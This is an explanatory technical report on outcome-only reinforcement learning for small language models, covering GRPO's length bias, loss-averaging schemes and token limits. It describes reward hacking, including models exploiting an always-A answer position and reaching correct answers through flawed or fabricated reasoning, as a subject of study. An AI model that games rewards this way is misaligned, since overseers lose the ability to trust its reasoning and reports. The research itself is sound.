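# Length hacking and malformed reasoning in small language models trained on outcome-only reward

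## What outcome-only reward checks and what it leaves free

Reinforcement learning with an outcome-only reward fine-tunes a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. Each response contains the model's working, called the reasoning trace, followed by a final answer, and tags usually separate the two. The program, called the verifier, returns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A second model can also serve as the verifier. The trace isn't scored, so it can become long, blank or gibberish while the reward holds steady or even rises. This report covers small models, with about 0.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

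Fine-tuning usually starts with imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives questions with written solutions, and each update makes the solution's next token (a word or part of one) slightly more probable given the text before it. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) briefly trained three Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters this way before reinforcement learning, so that the models would follow instructions and reason at a basic level. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, the verifier scores them, and updates make the higher-scoring ones more probable. This stage requires only questions and their correct answers.

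The verifier can be very simple. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their verifier extracts the final number from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it lies within 0.00001 of the reference answer.

The recipe became popular in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model with 671 billion parameters. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) skipped the imitation stage and went straight to reinforcement learning, hypothesizing that human-written reasoning might limit what the model could discover. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and responses grew steadily longer. The reasoning traces were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. A format reward, weighted equally with the outcome reward, encouraged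 the model to put its reasoning between tags, whatever the reasoning contained, so the training was not strictly outcome-only. The company also released smaller models distilled from the project, which were trained to imitate a larger model's outputs. Several of the small-model experiments below start from one of them.

### One GRPO step on one question

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a second network alongside the model. This value network, typically about as large as the model, predicts how much reward to expect from each point in a response, and PPO reinforces whatever does better than predicted. PPO also caps how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps the cap but drops the value network. GRPO instead samples several responses to the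 same question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparing responses within one question accounts for differences in difficulty between questions.

Take the question "Three pencils cost 45 cents. What do seven cost?", with the answer 105. The model samples four responses:

- one finds 15 cents per pencil, multiplies by seven and answers 105;
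- one multiplies 45 by seven and answers 315;
- one finds 15 cents per pencil, slips in the multiplication and answers 95;
- one adds 45 and seven and answers 52.

The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and the mean is 0.25. The advantage of response *i* is its distance from the mean in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{s}$$

where *r* is a response's reward, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of all *G* responses, here four. The standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4) ≈ 0.433. So the correct response gets 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. This follows the formula in Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, which divides by *G*. Code that divides by *G* − 1 gives +1.5 and −0.5 instead, with the same signs and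 a slightly smaller push.

The update then makes the tokens in the correct response more likely and those in the other three less likely, in proportion to their advantages. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if all four responses had earned the same reward, because all were right or all were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the question would contribute nothing to the update. A real step pools many questions; R1-Zero used 32 per step, with 16 responses to each.

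Many versions of the loss also include a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. A coefficient sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty for drifting from the reference model has weakened over time. Its coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1-Zero, whose developers also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps. In TRL, a widely used open-source training library, the coefficient now defaults to zero, according to the settings listed in Mintlify's *grpo trainer*. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for dropping the penalty because a learned reward model is accurate only near the text it learned from, whereas a rule that compares two numbers stays accurate however far the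 model moves. That is a fair argument about answers, but with the coefficient at zero, no term in the loss keeps the wording of the reasoning close to ordinary language.

### Every token gets the same credit

GRPO computes one advantage per response and applies it to every token in that response. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this from first principles. If the only reward arrives at the end, the total return is the same from every token, and so is the group mean, so the difference between them is also the same at every token. If the correct response in the pencil example opened with "Great question, let me think about this carefully," those words would get an advantage of +1.73, the same as the step that multiplies 15 by seven.

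The response that answered 95 has the reverse problem. Its first step was right, but every token of that step gets −0.58, just as the slip does. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) treats it as a basic limitation of the method that sound reasoning before an error gets the same penalty as whatever comes after it. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also presents evidence, from models trained with GRPO, PPO and a third algorithm, that only a small fraction of token positions carry the useful signal, although the update covers all of them.

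How much harm this does depends on how well the credit averages out across responses and questions. If all four responses open with the same stock phrase, the phrase gets +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which cancels out. (The original GRPO loss also divides by response length, which prevents exact cancellation and biases training toward particular lengths.) If the phrase appears only in the correct response, it gets the full +1.73, whether or not it helped. Such coincidences should average out over thousands of questions, but less so with small groups or short runs. Training still reinforces any habit that appears more often with correct answers than with wrong ones, even if the habit contributes nothing.

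### Same answer, same reward

Two traces that end in 105 earn the same reward of 1, though one may find the unit price and multiply while the other adds 45 and 60 for no stated reason. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call this compression because the score maps many behaviours onto one number, so a valid derivation and a fabricated one can become indistinguishable to the training process. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, formalizes this as a case in which many traces are equally optimal.

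A correct answer can also come from a surface cue, a feature that predicts reward in training but has no bearing on why the answer is right. Option position, length and stock phrases can all be surface cues. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) turns GSM8K problems into four-option questions, 1,266 of them for training, and in one version always puts the correct option at A. Every label in that version is correct and the verifier makes no mistakes, but a model that always picks A gets full reward without doing any arithmetic.

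A serious counterargument is that outcome-only reward reinforces sound reasoning anyway, because sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often. Wen and colleagues prove a version of this. Their result compares α, the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, with β, the chance that an unsound one does. If α is larger than β and the group is large, sound traces have a positive advantage on average and unsound traces have a negative one. The size of these advantages depends on the gap between α and β. When half the traces are sound, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the average advantages are about +0.61 and −0.61. If β rises to 0.85, they shrink to about ±0.08. In the always-A data, a trace that picks A for no reason is right every time, so β is 1 for such traces and the theorem's condition fails.

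Published measurements disagree widely on how often flawed reasoning reaches right answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare solutions with reference solutions on MATH-500, a set of free-response competition problems, and found that mismatches between answer and reasoning were extremely rare. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored 10,734 traces from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and classed 50% to 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model, as resting on flawed reasoning. Lucky guessing probably doesn't explain the second result, because the rate was slightly lower on the study's multiple-choice science test (51%) than on free-response GSM8K (55%), where guessing is harder. I suspect the rate is higher in the second study because its strict threshold counts slips in broadly sound solutions,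 but the two studies also used different models and problems.

Neither of those measurements isolates the effect of outcome-only training. Palandye and colleagues come closer to doing so. Their model scored 33.13% on GSM8K before training, when it answered without written reasoning, and 53.75% after training on the outcome reward alone. On a sample of 45 questions, the share of logically well-formed traces fell from 0.56 to 0.40. That is a difference of about seven traces, which suggests a decline but leaves its size very uncertain.

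### The failures to tell apart

A reasoning trace that the reward doesn't check can go wrong in several ways, which need different remedies. The examples here are invented, and all but one are answers to the pencil question.

- Too long: the trace reaches 105 in its second line, then confirms it by five more methods over 900 words.
- Repetitive: "So the total is 105. Wait, let me check. So the total is 105. Wait, let me check", until the token limit.
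- Missing or empty: an opening tag, a closing tag, nothing between them, and then 105.
- Unreadable: "45 trio split, unit unit fifteen, sieben mal, ergo 105."
- Led by a surface cue: in a multiple-choice version, "Option A fits the pattern, so A."
- Independent of the question: "I identify the given quantities, choose the right operation and verify the result", word for word the same for a question about train timetables.

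A malformed trace is one that is missing, empty, wrongly tagged, looping or unreadable. Length hacking means gaining reward by changing the length of a response without answering better. A person can spot a loop or an empty pair of tags by reading one response, but a trace that follows a cue or ignores the question may read well. To detect that fault, someone has to change the cue or the question and compare the resulting traces.

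### Why small models are a special case

GRPO needs at least one correct response in a group, and a weak model often fails to produce one. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gives the probability that a group carries no signal as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where *p* is the chance that a single response is correct and *G* is the number of responses in the group. At *p* = 0.05, about 81% of groups carry no signal with four samples, and about 44% still carry none with 16. The paper also reports that every sample from a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed on 45.6% of prompts in the MATH competition dataset and 82.9% in the harder DAPO-MATH. One epoch of training reduced these rates only to 39.9% and 78.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model started at 41.7% and 79.2%, so within this range question difficulty affects the failure rate far more than model size does.

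Training on hard questions can lower accuracy as well as waste computation. Yadav and colleagues found that their 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 38.4% on MATH after training on the easier levels and 36.6% after training on all levels. The 0.5-billion model fell from 21.5% to 18.7%, and the 3-billion model barely changed. They suspect that noisy gradients caused the drops. With a pure 1-or-0 reward, a group of four wrong responses should provide no learning signal, but their reward also gave credit for correct formatting, which can differ between wrong responses. Updates on such a group would then depend only on formatting. This formatting explanation is untested.

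Partial credit is another way to create reward differences within a group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rewards for a 0.8-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search tool. At the matched training length, the reward that counted only exact matches gave the lowest scores with every random seed, even when the models were scored on exact match. The study covers one model, one training corpus and three seeds.

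Token limits are also tighter on small budgets. R1-Zero's developers allowed 32,768 tokens per response and later 65,536. Palandye and colleagues allowed 1,024, and the TRL default is 256. A response that hits the limit before its final answer normally scores 0, however good its reasoning was. Yadav and colleagues saw this on the hardest MATH problems, where traces from their 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models averaged nearly 400 tokens and frequently lost coherence or hit the limit.

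Distilled models run into the response length limit more often because they have learned to write at length from their teacher. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) trained three models on GSM8K. The distilled one, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote roughly 450 to 500 tokens per response and often hit the limit. The other two, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, wrote about 150 to 180 tokens and almost never hit it. The distilled model also had the highest accuracy of the three, so its long traces were hardly a defect in themselves.

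In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, Dang and Ngo (2025) trained the same distilled model with a 4,096-token limit, six samples per question and a reward for accuracy and format. Accuracy on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, rose from 63% to 70% within 100 steps. After 200 steps, it dropped below 60% as responses lengthened again and filled with unreadable and non-English text.

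## Choosing how the loss is averaged over a response

A GRPO update sums the loss over thousands of tokens, and the trainer has to choose what to divide the sum by. This choice can create length bias, a tendency toward longer or shorter responses that comes from the loss calculation rather than the reward.

Write $L_i$ for the number of tokens in response *i*, and $S_i$ for the sum of what those tokens contribute. A token's contribution is the response's advantage times the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling time, subject to the cap that GRPO takes over from PPO. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, set three common averages side by side:

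$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{L_1}+\dots+\frac{S_G}{L_G}\right)$$

$$J_{\text{DAPO}}=\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{L_1+\dots+L_G}$$

$$J_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}=\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{G\,M}$$

GRPO divides the sum of each response's token losses by that response's length. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, divides the sum over the whole group by the total number of tokens in the group. DAPO also makes a separate change to how it treats responses that hit the token limit. Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), from Liu and colleagues, divides by a constant *M*, such as the token limit. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the advantage is the reward minus the group mean.

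Suppose the correct response to the pencil question has 200 tokens and the three wrong ones have 200, 400 and 2,000. The advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO and DAPO, and +0.75 and −0.25 under Dr. GRPO. With *M* set to 2,500, each token gets the following push, in ten-thousandths:

| Response | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | +21.7 | +6.2 | +0.75 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −7.2 | −2.1 | −0.25 |
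| Wrong, 400 tokens | −3.6 | −2.1 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.7 | −2.1 | −0.25 |

The ratios within a column matter more than differences in size between columns, because common optimizers such as AdamW largely cancel a constant factor. GRPO pushes each token of the 2,000-token failure down a tenth as hard as each token of the 200-token failure. The other two schemes push every token in a failed response down equally, so the longest failure, with 2,000 of the 2,600 tokens in failed responses, receives 77% of the total downward push, compared with a third under GRPO.

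The divisor also affects habits unrelated to length. When a stock phrase opens all four responses, the pushes on it still cancel under DAPO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO they add up to about +10, nearly half of what the phrase would get if it appeared only in the correct response. The total is positive only because the correct response is short. If the correct response were the longest of the four, GRPO would push the phrase down instead.

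### Where the bias comes from

Liu and colleagues derive the unbiased version from the basic policy gradient formula. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. To raise the expected reward, the update multiplies the gradient of that whole sum by the reward. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, reduces noise without changing the expected update. No step in the derivation involves dividing by length.

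Dividing by length therefore means training on a different score, the advantage divided by the length. In the example, the 200-token failure scores −0.0029 and the 2,000-token failure scores −0.0003. A model that can't find the right answer can still improve this score by giving a longer wrong answer. Among correct responses, shorter ones score higher, so a right answer in 200 tokens scores ten times as much as one in 2,000. Whether responses grow or shrink overall depends partly on how often the model is right.

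Dividing by the standard deviation creates a second bias, between questions. In a group of eight responses, the standard deviation is 0.33 when one is correct and 0.5 when four are correct, so the division raises the first question's weight relative to the second by a factor of about 1.5. Very hard and very easy questions therefore gain influence, provided their groups contain at least one correct and one incorrect response.

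Switching from GRPO to PPO doesn't necessarily remove the length bias. The PPO formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations, including those in TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, and all five did. They suspect the habit came from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. A trainer who wants to know which average a run uses has to read the code that computes the loss.

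### GRPO against Dr. GRPO on small models

To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on questions from MATH with an outcome-only reward, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, responses lengthened as the reward rose. When the reward gains slowed, the GRPO model's responses kept getting longer, while the length of the Dr. GRPO model's responses stayed under control. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were substantially shorter than the GRPO model's.

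In its original form, Llama-3.2-3B gained little from reinforcement learning. After additional pretraining on mathematical text, its accuracy and response length rose together under GRPO, a pattern that many people had taken, after DeepSeek-R1-Zero, as the emergence of long reasoning. Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length, so at least part of the apparent emergence was an effect of the loss.

These comparisons change two things at once, since Dr. GRPO drops both the length divisor and the standard deviation. But two other studies also suggest that the extra length comes from wrong answers.

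In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They compared GRPO with two simpler methods that sample responses and fine-tune on them directly. One used only correct responses, and response length stayed roughly constant. The other also trained the model to make wrong responses less likely. Under that method and GRPO, wrong responses first became shorter and then much longer, while correct responses lengthened only slightly.

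In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, once on only the correct responses and once on only the wrong ones. When they capped responses at 8,192 tokens, the AIME 2024 score fell by 5.3 points for the model trained on wrong responses and by 3.8 for the model trained on correct ones. The larger drop suggests that the model trained on wrong responses relied more on long responses, although the researchers interpret it as a weaker fit to the training data.

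It makes more sense to keep wrong responses and correct their weights than to discard them, because training only on correct responses can lower accuracy. In the Countdown experiment, the method that trained only on correct responses reached 53.6%, compared with 65.9% for the version that used both kinds and 71.4% for GRPO. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, however, the correct-only method beat both. Mu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on correct responses fell from 55.3% to 49.2% on AIME 2024.

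### The objection that the sum grows too

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) agree that wrong answers drive up response length but reject this explanation. They point out that a longer response has a larger divisor but also more terms in the sum being divided. They are right about the value of the loss. At the start of an update, every probability ratio is 1, so GRPO's average for a response equals its advantage, whether the response has 200 tokens or 2,000.

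The model learns from the gradient, though, and the growing sum does not offset the effect of dividing by length there. Each response should contribute the gradient of its entire log-probability, a sum that should have more terms for longer responses. Dividing by length shrinks that contribution for long responses and so changes which responses the update favours. Liu and colleagues' account is correct on this point.

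Fatemi and colleagues offer an alternative based on the special token that ends a response. Suppose a wrong response stops after 200 tokens. They prove that, with the earlier tokens held fixed, lowering the probability of the end token at that position lowers the loss. An update that does this makes the model more likely to continue from there. If the response was correct, raising the end token's probability lowers the loss.

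The theorem is right, but it holds for any positive divisor, so it can't explain why changing the divisor changes the length. It also leaves out an opposing effect. A wrong response of 2,000 tokens contains 1,999 places where the model could have stopped and didn't. The update also lowers the probability of the tokens the model chose there, which makes stopping earlier more likely.

With a constant divisor, these two effects cancel on average if every response has the same advantage, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. They don't cancel with division by length, because the update strongly lowers the probability of the end token in short failures but only weakly lowers the probability of continuing in long ones. The end-token effect then systematically pushes the model toward longer failures.

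Their theorem about correct responses relies on the same factor. It implies that when two correct responses have equal advantages, the first tokens of the shorter one are usually reinforced more strongly. If the responses have 200 and 800 tokens and are otherwise alike, the reinforcement is four times as strong in the shorter one, a difference that comes directly from dividing by length. So this part of their analysis supports Liu and colleagues, despite the stated disagreement.

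### PPO on problems the model cannot solve

The analysis of PPO adds something new. PPO usually spreads credit backward from the final reward with a fading factor λ, often 0.95. A token ten places before the end gets about 60% of the final token's credit, and a token 100 places before gets less than 1%. However long the response, these shares sum to at most 1/(1 − λ), which is 20 when λ is 0.95. For a response of *T* tokens, Fatemi and colleagues show that the average loss behaves like

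$$\text{average loss}\;\propto\;\frac{-R}{(1-\lambda)\,T}+\text{error},\qquad |\text{error}|\lesssim\frac{\epsilon}{1-\lambda}$$

Here *R* is the final reward minus the value network's prediction just before it, and ε is the largest change in that network's predictions between neighbouring tokens. If *R* is −0.5, the main term is 10/*T*, or 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000, so long failures have a lower loss than short ones. The reverse is true of responses with a positive *R*.

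The *T* in the denominator comes from averaging over the response, which Liu and colleagues had found in PPO code. But the fading factor favours long failures even without averaging. If the model stops now and is wrong, the decision to stop receives the full penalty, whereas if it writes another 500 tokens and is wrong, almost none of the penalty reaches the decision to continue. Once the value network has learned to predict failure, *R* shrinks toward zero and so does this incentive.

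The theorem is weak for long responses, where it matters most, because its error term doesn't shrink as responses grow. At λ = 0.95, the error can be as large as about 20ε. For a 10,000-token response, this bound exceeds the main term unless neighbouring predictions differ by less than 0.00005. Errors of opposite sign may cancel in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

The experiment by Fatemi and colleagues is more persuasive. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on four problems from OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level questions. They chose problems that the model failed even after extensive sampling, so the reward stayed at −0.5 throughout. Responses, which were capped at 20,000 tokens, grew longer during training, and the loss fell as they did. Changes in reward couldn't have caused this growth, so the researchers distinguish it from reward hacking. The effects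 of averaging and the fading factor can't be separated in this run, because both were present.

When the problems were solvable, responses instead became shorter as accuracy rose. This happened with both PPO and GRPO on all three sets of four AIME 2024 problems, on which the starting model's success rates were 37.5%, 25% and 16%.

They then proposed a second phase of training to shorten a model's reasoning, using PPO on only eight MATH problems that the model sometimes solved. The same 1.5-billion-parameter model changed as follows:

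| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| AMC23 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |

All three mathematics scores fell slightly, although the paper describes accuracy as preserved or improved. The average rose only because of MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice science test. For many uses, cutting the text by more than half is worth losing one to three points in mathematics. The model with shorter responses was also less sensitive to sampling. When it always chose the most probable token, it still scored 81% on MATH-500, whereas the original model dropped to 70%.

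### When every response in the group is wrong

GRPO behaves differently on unsolvable problems because it compares responses only with each other. Fatemi and colleagues write the advantage for a group of *N* responses, *k* of them correct, as

$$A=\begin{cases}\sqrt{(N-k)/k} & \text{if the response is correct}\\[2pt]-\sqrt{k/(N-k)} & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

When no response in a group succeeds (*k* = 0), every advantage is zero. The end-token effect and the length divisor both act by scaling the advantage, so neither does anything in these groups. The push toward longer failures under GRPO therefore comes from groups with at least one success, where the wrong responses have negative advantages.

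When every response in a group is wrong, the policy term contributes no gradient, so any gradient must come from other terms in the loss, chiefly the KL penalty. When the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on four OlympiadBench problems, the reward and the policy term stayed at zero, and the outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They think this probably happened because a short response accumulates less KL penalty than a long one.

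That explanation is incomplete. In the standard GRPO formula, the KL penalty is averaged over the response's tokens, so a longer response doesn't automatically incur a larger penalty. The penalty is also zero while the model still matches its reference. In the researchers' measurements, the reference model's wrong answers on MATH-500 averaged 11,519 tokens, so a penalty for departing from that model should discourage a collapse to 80 tokens. Some detail of the implementation may account for the result, but the researchers don't identify it in their published analysis.

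Groups without a reward signal are common in ordinary datasets too. Mu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each problem in two popular training sets. Only 46.9% of the problems in DeepScaleR-40K and 27.1% of those in OpenThought-114K produced both right and wrong answers. In a large dataset, some problems in each batch still supply a signal, which dilutes the effect of the groups without one. When the dataset has only a handful of problems, the KL term can dominate the update. Setting the KL coefficient to zero removes that risk, as does dropping groups whose rewards are all equal, which DAPO does.

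### Later comparisons of averaging schemes

Later experiments only partly support the idea that removing the division by length improves results, and one reason is noise. He et al. argue that the random variation in a response's gradient grows roughly in proportion to the response's length, which they checked by sampling 128 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to one mathematics question. An average that gives long responses full weight therefore lets the noisiest samples dominate. In the four-response example, their formula puts the noise relative to the size of the update about 1.5 times as high under DAPO or Dr. GRPO as under GRPO.

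Their method, VL Norm, gives response *i* the weight

$$w_i=\frac{1}{M\,Z\,L_i^{\alpha}},\qquad Z=\frac{1}{L_1^{\alpha}}+\dots+\frac{1}{L_G^{\alpha}}$$

With α = 0, this is Dr. GRPO's average. With α = 1, it minimizes the noise under the paper's assumptions. The weights in a group always add up to 1/*M*, so updates don't shrink as responses get longer during training, whereas GRPO's do.

He et al. call VL Norm unbiased, but their proof treats response lengths as fixed, while in training they depend on the model being trained. At α = 1, each token of the 2,000-token failure is still pushed down only a tenth as hard as each token of the 200-token failure, as under GRPO. At α = 0.75, the shorter failure's tokens are pushed down about 5.6 times as hard. VL Norm corrects the overall size of the update but keeps most or all of the preference for long failures over short ones.

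They compared the schemes on Countdown and on mathematics, with 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and a limit of 3,072 tokens. The scores below are percentages averaged over eight samples per question, at each run's best checkpoint:

| Averaging scheme | Countdown, 3B | Countdown, 7B | Mathematics, 3B | Mathematics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 81.1 | 82.7 | 50.9 | 57.3 |
| DAPO | 80.0 | 80.4 | 50.5 | 57.8 |
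| Constant divisor, standard deviation kept | 78.1 | 79.0 | 50.2 | 57.6 |
| Dr. GRPO in full | 75.5 | 80.9 | 50.6 | 57.9 |
| VL Norm, α = 0.75 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| VL Norm, α = 1 | 84.7 | 82.1 | 50.6 | 59.0 |

On mathematics, the first four rows are within 0.7 points of each other at each model size, too close to rank. On Countdown, GRPO clearly beats the constant divisor. Models often ran past the token limit on that task, and a noisy average does the most harm on long, useless responses. Only the divisor changes in the third row, a test missing from Liu and colleagues' experiments, and removing the division by length shows no gain in accuracy.

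Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found the opposite ranking on a different small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They trained it and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the same mathematics problems, with limits of about 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. GRPO's average did worse than the other methods, including DAPO's average, on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but performed comparably on the distilled model.

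They trace the difference to how much lengths vary among responses to the same question. Early in training, the standard deviation of length within a question was 1.10 times the mean for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.45 times the mean for the distilled model. When lengths vary as much as they did for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, weights of one over the length also vary widely, and the updates become unstable. They also measured length bias as the mean length of correct responses minus that of wrong ones, divided by the overall mean. For the four responses in the pencil example, it is (200 − 867)/700, or about −0.95. Under GRPO, the length bias of Qwen3-1.7B-Base became large and negative, meaning that its wrong responses were much longer than its correct ones.

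This result is compatible with the finding that GRPO's average is less noisy, because the noise formula doesn't account for the harm of pushing the model in the wrong direction. Another result from the same study may explain why that harm was large here. Across the methods tested, including several with explicit length penalties, Qwen3-1.7B-Base generally scored higher when it wrote more. A loss that gives extra weight to short correct answers may hold back a model that still has to learn to reason at length.

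The distilled model had already learned that from its teacher, and its accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. Nohara and colleagues sampled up to 64 answers per problem to see what went wrong on either side of the peak. When responses were too long, the most common answer was right about as often, or more often, but the other answers scattered more widely. The most common answer was wrong more often when responses were too short. The peak remained when they doubled the evaluation limit to about 64,000 tokens, so truncation doesn't explain it. Runs with GRPO's or DAPO's average and no length penalty produced responses longer than the peak length, so changing the divisor alone didn't bring this model to its best length.

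They also found a cause of length change unrelated to the divisor. When they made several updates from each batch of sampled responses, the responses got shorter and benchmark scores fell. Making one update per batch restored steady growth. A trainer who sees responses shrinking should check the number of updates per batch before attributing the change to how the loss is averaged.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, show that dividing by length can also shorten responses. They studied Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for the whole response:

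$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\right)^{1/L_i}$$

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the model assigns to the full response *y* before or after the update. The exponent puts a factor of 1/*L* into the gradient, so GSPO has the same bias as GRPO, and GSPO's cap on the ratio makes the bias stronger. When a response's ratio moves too far, GSPO drops the entire response from the update, whereas GRPO would drop only some of its tokens. In the usual configuration, the cap is tighter for decreases in probability than for increases, so it removes more wrong responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones among them.

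In a controlled comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles images and text, GRPO lengthened responses and GSPO shortened them. The proposed fix, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term in the loss by the response's length, which cancels the factor of 1/*L*. On the text-only Qwen2.5-7B base model, the average over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.3% with GSPO to 41.3% with LUSPO, and responses grew from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens. The reward in these runs also included a bonus for correct formatting and a penalty for responses close to the length limit, but it was the same for both methods.

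The training data can outweigh the effect of loss averaging on response length. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder mathematics problems to the image-and-text data, responses grew longer even under GSPO. LUSPO still scored higher than GSPO, 45.9% to 43.6%.

### What speaks for each choice

A constant divisor is the best choice when the trainer wants to interpret changes in length. If responses grow under Dr. GRPO, the reward is a more likely cause than it would be under GRPO. The constant makes updates noisier, though larger batches can reduce the noise. It also rescales the loss, so a KL coefficient or gradient limit tuned for GRPO may need adjusting. Whether to divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards is a separate decision, and the evidence is mixed. In He and colleagues' runs, dropping this division lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's Countdown score by 2.6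 points and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 1.9.

DAPO's average weights all tokens in a group equally and needs no constant. It did better than GRPO's on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where response lengths varied most. But if the code divides by each group's own token count, a token in a group of 28,000 gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a group of 2,800. Hard questions tend to get longer responses, so this reduces their influence. Dividing by the token count of the whole batch avoids the problem. The main difference from a constant divisor is then that the step size varies from batch to batch.

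GRPO's original average is a reasonable choice when responses to the same question have similar lengths, as they do with many distilled models, or when extremely long responses would otherwise dominate the updates. VL Norm is a plausible replacement in the second case, though the evidence for it comes from its developers' experiments.

For a small base model whose responses vary widely in length, dividing the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the batch or by a constant is the safer starting point. Under any scheme, the trainer should plot the lengths of correct and wrong responses separately, on a fixed set of questions. If only the wrong responses are getting longer, the extra text is poor evidence of better reasoning.

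## Setting a token limit and rewarding or penalising length

Even when the reward depends only on correctness, responses can grow until they exceed the token limit. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, saw this happen to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both models had first learned to write long traces by imitating QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger reasoning model. The researchers then trained them with PPO and a reward of 1 for each correct answer, in a 16,384-token window with 2,048 tokens for the prompt and 14,336 for the response. Both models' traces lengthened until they reached the limit, and accuracy then fell, in some iterations to almost zero. Length fluctuated more in Llama, the weaker model.

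The PPO loss may have caused some of the growth in response length, because the runs used OpenRLHF, one of the libraries in which Liu and colleagues found that the loss is divided by response length. Accuracy fell because responses cut off at the token limit receive no reward.

### The limit as a hidden length penalty

If a share *q* of responses finish and a share *p* of the finished ones are correct, the average reward is *qp*. Suppose longer reasoning raises *p* from 60% to 65% but also raises the truncation rate (the share of responses cut off at the limit) from 2% to 12%. The average reward then falls from 0.59 to 0.57, so under this limit the update discourages longer reasoning even though it makes finished responses more accurate.

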